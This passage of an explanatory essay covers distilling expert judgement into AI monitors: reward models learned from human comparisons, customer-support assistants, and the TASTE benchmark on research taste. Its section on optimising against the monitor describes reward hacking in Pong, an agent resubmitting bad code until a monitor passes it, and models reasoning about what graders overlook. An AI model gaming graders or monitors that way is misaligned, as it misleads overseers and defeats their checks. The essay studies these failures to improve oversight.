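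But a low C in one task doesn't mean C will be low elsewhere. The psychologists saw only the 11 scores, so the only extra knowledge they could use was about how the scores combine, and a more flexible model could have learned that too. A nurse at a bedside can see things that nobody has entered in the chart, such as an infant's colour. If those observations are valid, they raise C, and a model can't learn to use them from the chart alone.

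An organisation also needs to know the truth to calculate C. With only the expert's verdicts, it can see how often the expert departs from the formula but not whether the expert is right to do so. It could investigate just the disagreements. If a monitor and a fraud analyst disagreed about 50 payments out of 1,000, for example, the company could phone the 50 customers involved. If the analyst was usually right, the monitor would be missing something, and that would be a reason to keep a person.

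### Learning from comparisons

Goldberg's method needs a list of cues, and nobody has such a list for a video or an essay. Neural networks can learn their own cues from the raw material. People also find it hard to give consistent scores, but they can often say which of two things is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network on such comparisons, a method that developers later adapted to train language models.

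A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a score, or reward, and adds the scores up. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), then

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The probability that the person picks A is 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.73 when A is ahead by 1, and 0.95 when A is ahead by 3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious. Meanwhile, the robot practises movements that earn more predicted reward, and the person compares clips of its latest attempts.

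In this way, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The researchers relied only on their ability to recognise a good backflip. Nobody had written a formula for one, and they thought it unclear how anyone would.

The method also needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the software did. But a reward model can't learn a judgement that people can't make from what they see. In the video game Q*bert, software trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect the short clips were too confusing to judge.

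To choose which comparisons to request, Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This should save an expert's time, but in some tasks it worked worse than choosing clips at random.

### Optimising against the monitor

A system that learns from a reward model changes its behaviour to suit the model, and this can turn a small error into a large one. Goldberg's formula did not have this problem, because the patients did not change their answers to suit it.

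Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in Pong, a simple version of table tennis. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what matters in the game. The software that trained on it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips came from an unskilled player and probably contained nothing like these rallies. The reward model gave the rallies high scores without having any human verdicts on them.

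A monitor that is accurate on ordinary items can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose it wrongly passes one in a thousand bad pieces of code. If a coding agent submits one bad piece, the monitor will almost certainly stop it. But if the agent keeps producing new bad versions until one passes, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. If developers also train the agent on what passed, it may learn to produce that kind of code on the first attempt. Fraudsters probe payment filters in much the same way, but an agent in training can make far more attempts.

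Recent models give reasons to take this seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning by a model about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning isn't cheating in itself, just as a student who thinks about the marking scheme may still answer honestly. But a model can use it to work out what the grader overlooks, and developers can see the reasoning only if the model writes it down. OpenAI cautions that not observing failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

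The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or whether training against a grader caused it.

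The remedy in Pong was to keep asking people for comparisons as the software's behaviour changed. The same should help with any distilled monitor, but then the organisation can't dismiss its reviewers once the monitor has learned from them. It needs people who can still recognise failures, including kinds that didn't exist when the monitor was trained. Keeping some of their verdicts out of training would also help. If the monitor's scores for a system rise while the reviewers' scores stay the same or fall, the system is probably exploiting the monitor's mistakes.

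### Passing the skill back to people

A model trained on experts can also teach novices. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. Some received an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested replies as they typed, which they could use, edit or ignore.

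The assistant had learned from past chats labelled with their results, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. Its developers gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Much of what they did well, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer, was hard to put into instructions. Because the labels recorded what happened to the customer, the assistant could learn from more than an expert's opinion.

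With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not measurably improve. Workers with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as workers without it did after more than six. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the skilled ones. This is a much faster way to spread tacit knowledge than apprenticeship.

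The company didn't assign the assistant at random, and managers may have given it to promising people first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker's results before and after getting the assistant, and the improvement remained when they tried several ways of allowing for the order in which people received it. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers had similar results, although the researchers lacked data on its control group.

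The assistant sometimes broke down, which made it possible to check whether workers had learned anything from it. During these outages, they finished chats faster than they had before they got the assistant. The gain was small for those who had used it for a month and larger after three months, as one would expect if they were learning. The gain appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

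This result is more hopeful than that of the programming experiment, in which people with AI help learned less about a new library. The support workers had to read each suggestion, decide whether to send it, and then see how the customer reacted, so they got practice and feedback. But outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, so they couldn't tell whether the problems had been solved. And people who chose to follow the suggestions may have been keener to learn.

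With the assistant, the best workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a later randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Customer ratings rose most for the workers who had started with the lowest ratings. They fell for the top fifth, whose customers also became more likely to return with the same problem.

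One explanation is that a good worker accepts an adequate suggestion instead of thinking of a better reply. In the American company, top workers followed more of the suggestions as time went on, even though this did not help them. Their chats also served as training data for the next version of the assistant. If they mostly repeat its suggestions, the assistant will have less to learn from them and may struggle with new problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during the study. People who received later versions benefited about as much in their first month as those who received early ones.

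The assistant also helped less with the rarest problems, where past chats were scarce, than with moderately rare ones. It shortened chats by about 11% for the rarest problems, 14% for moderately rare ones and about 10% for the most common. When it had too few examples of a topic, it made no suggestion. That is a sensible design for a monitor too, since it would otherwise give confident verdicts on kinds of cases it has hardly seen.

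### Judging research proposals

Some judgements have so far proved hard to distil. Experienced researchers often have a sense, which they call taste, of which projects are worth doing. If AI systems are to do AI safety research with little supervision, something has to tell their good proposals from their bad ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can make this judgement as people do.

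Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. After scoring alone, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and the model being tested has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

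Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as being at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. They estimate that another experienced researcher would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between the models and the researchers is more reliable.

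Some of the models' errors have an identifiable cause. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models often chose the one that answered it better. Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right about only four or five of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. A consistent bias like this should be easier to correct than a lack of knowledge.

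Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others, just as precedents had mixed results in content moderation. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor guide to how that researcher would judge a proposal on a different subject.

Models can also be too generous when they judge proposals one at a time. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama 3.3 caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak, while passing all the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Asking a model to compare proposals, as TASTE does, at least prevents it from approving all of them.

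### Whether disagreement among experts limits the test

When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, so there may have been no shared judgement for a model to learn.

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

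agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53% means p is about 0.62. If one researcher's choices served as the answer key, a model that always gave the right answer would score only 62%. A test built on those first scores could hardly have distinguished an excellent model from a mediocre one.

Baig and colleagues improved the labels before they built the test. When they used only revised scores in which a researcher felt strongly confident, agreement rose to 68%. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often a proposal could appear. Agreement on the final 92 pairs was 77%, which makes p, the chance that a label is right, about 0.87. A perfect model would therefore score about 87%, and one that scored 60% would find the right answer about 64% of the time. Disagreement lowers the scores a little, but it doesn't explain why the models did so badly.

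The 77% may be too low. Most of the pairs came from different questions, so no other researcher had scored both proposals in many of them. Baig and colleagues then had to compare one person's score for the first proposal with another's for the second, and people use a five-point scale differently. For the 50 pairs where they could check directly, agreement was 83%.

But selecting these pairs limits the test to cases where a researcher was sure and saw a wide gap. A research director may need more help with close cases, and good performance on TASTE would not show that a model could judge those. It's also unclear what the right answer would be in such cases. When Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions, they attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. Another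 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. Averaging the scores would hide these differences without resolving them.

If the researchers have different but stable tastes, a monitor could learn each person's separately, as Goldberg's formulas did. Asking them to score the same proposals again after a few months would show how stable their tastes are. They also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

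Comparing models with a whole research community relies less on individual opinions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computer science with what researchers in those areas chose to work on, and found that the proposals fell well short of matching it. The models were better at finding the directions a community pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. A community can neglect good ideas, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the AI proposals were bad. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated them below human papers, most of all on their chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

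None of this establishes that the researchers' own taste is good. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, intuition is hard to acquire in research, because results take months to arrive and nobody learns what a rejected project would have found. The researchers in TASTE had at most four years to learn. A model that matched them perfectly might only reproduce the fashions of 2026. To test their taste, someone could carry out both proposals from a few dozen of the pairs and ask other researchers to judge the results without knowing which proposal had been preferred. This would be expensive with human researchers, but AI agents could now do much of the work.
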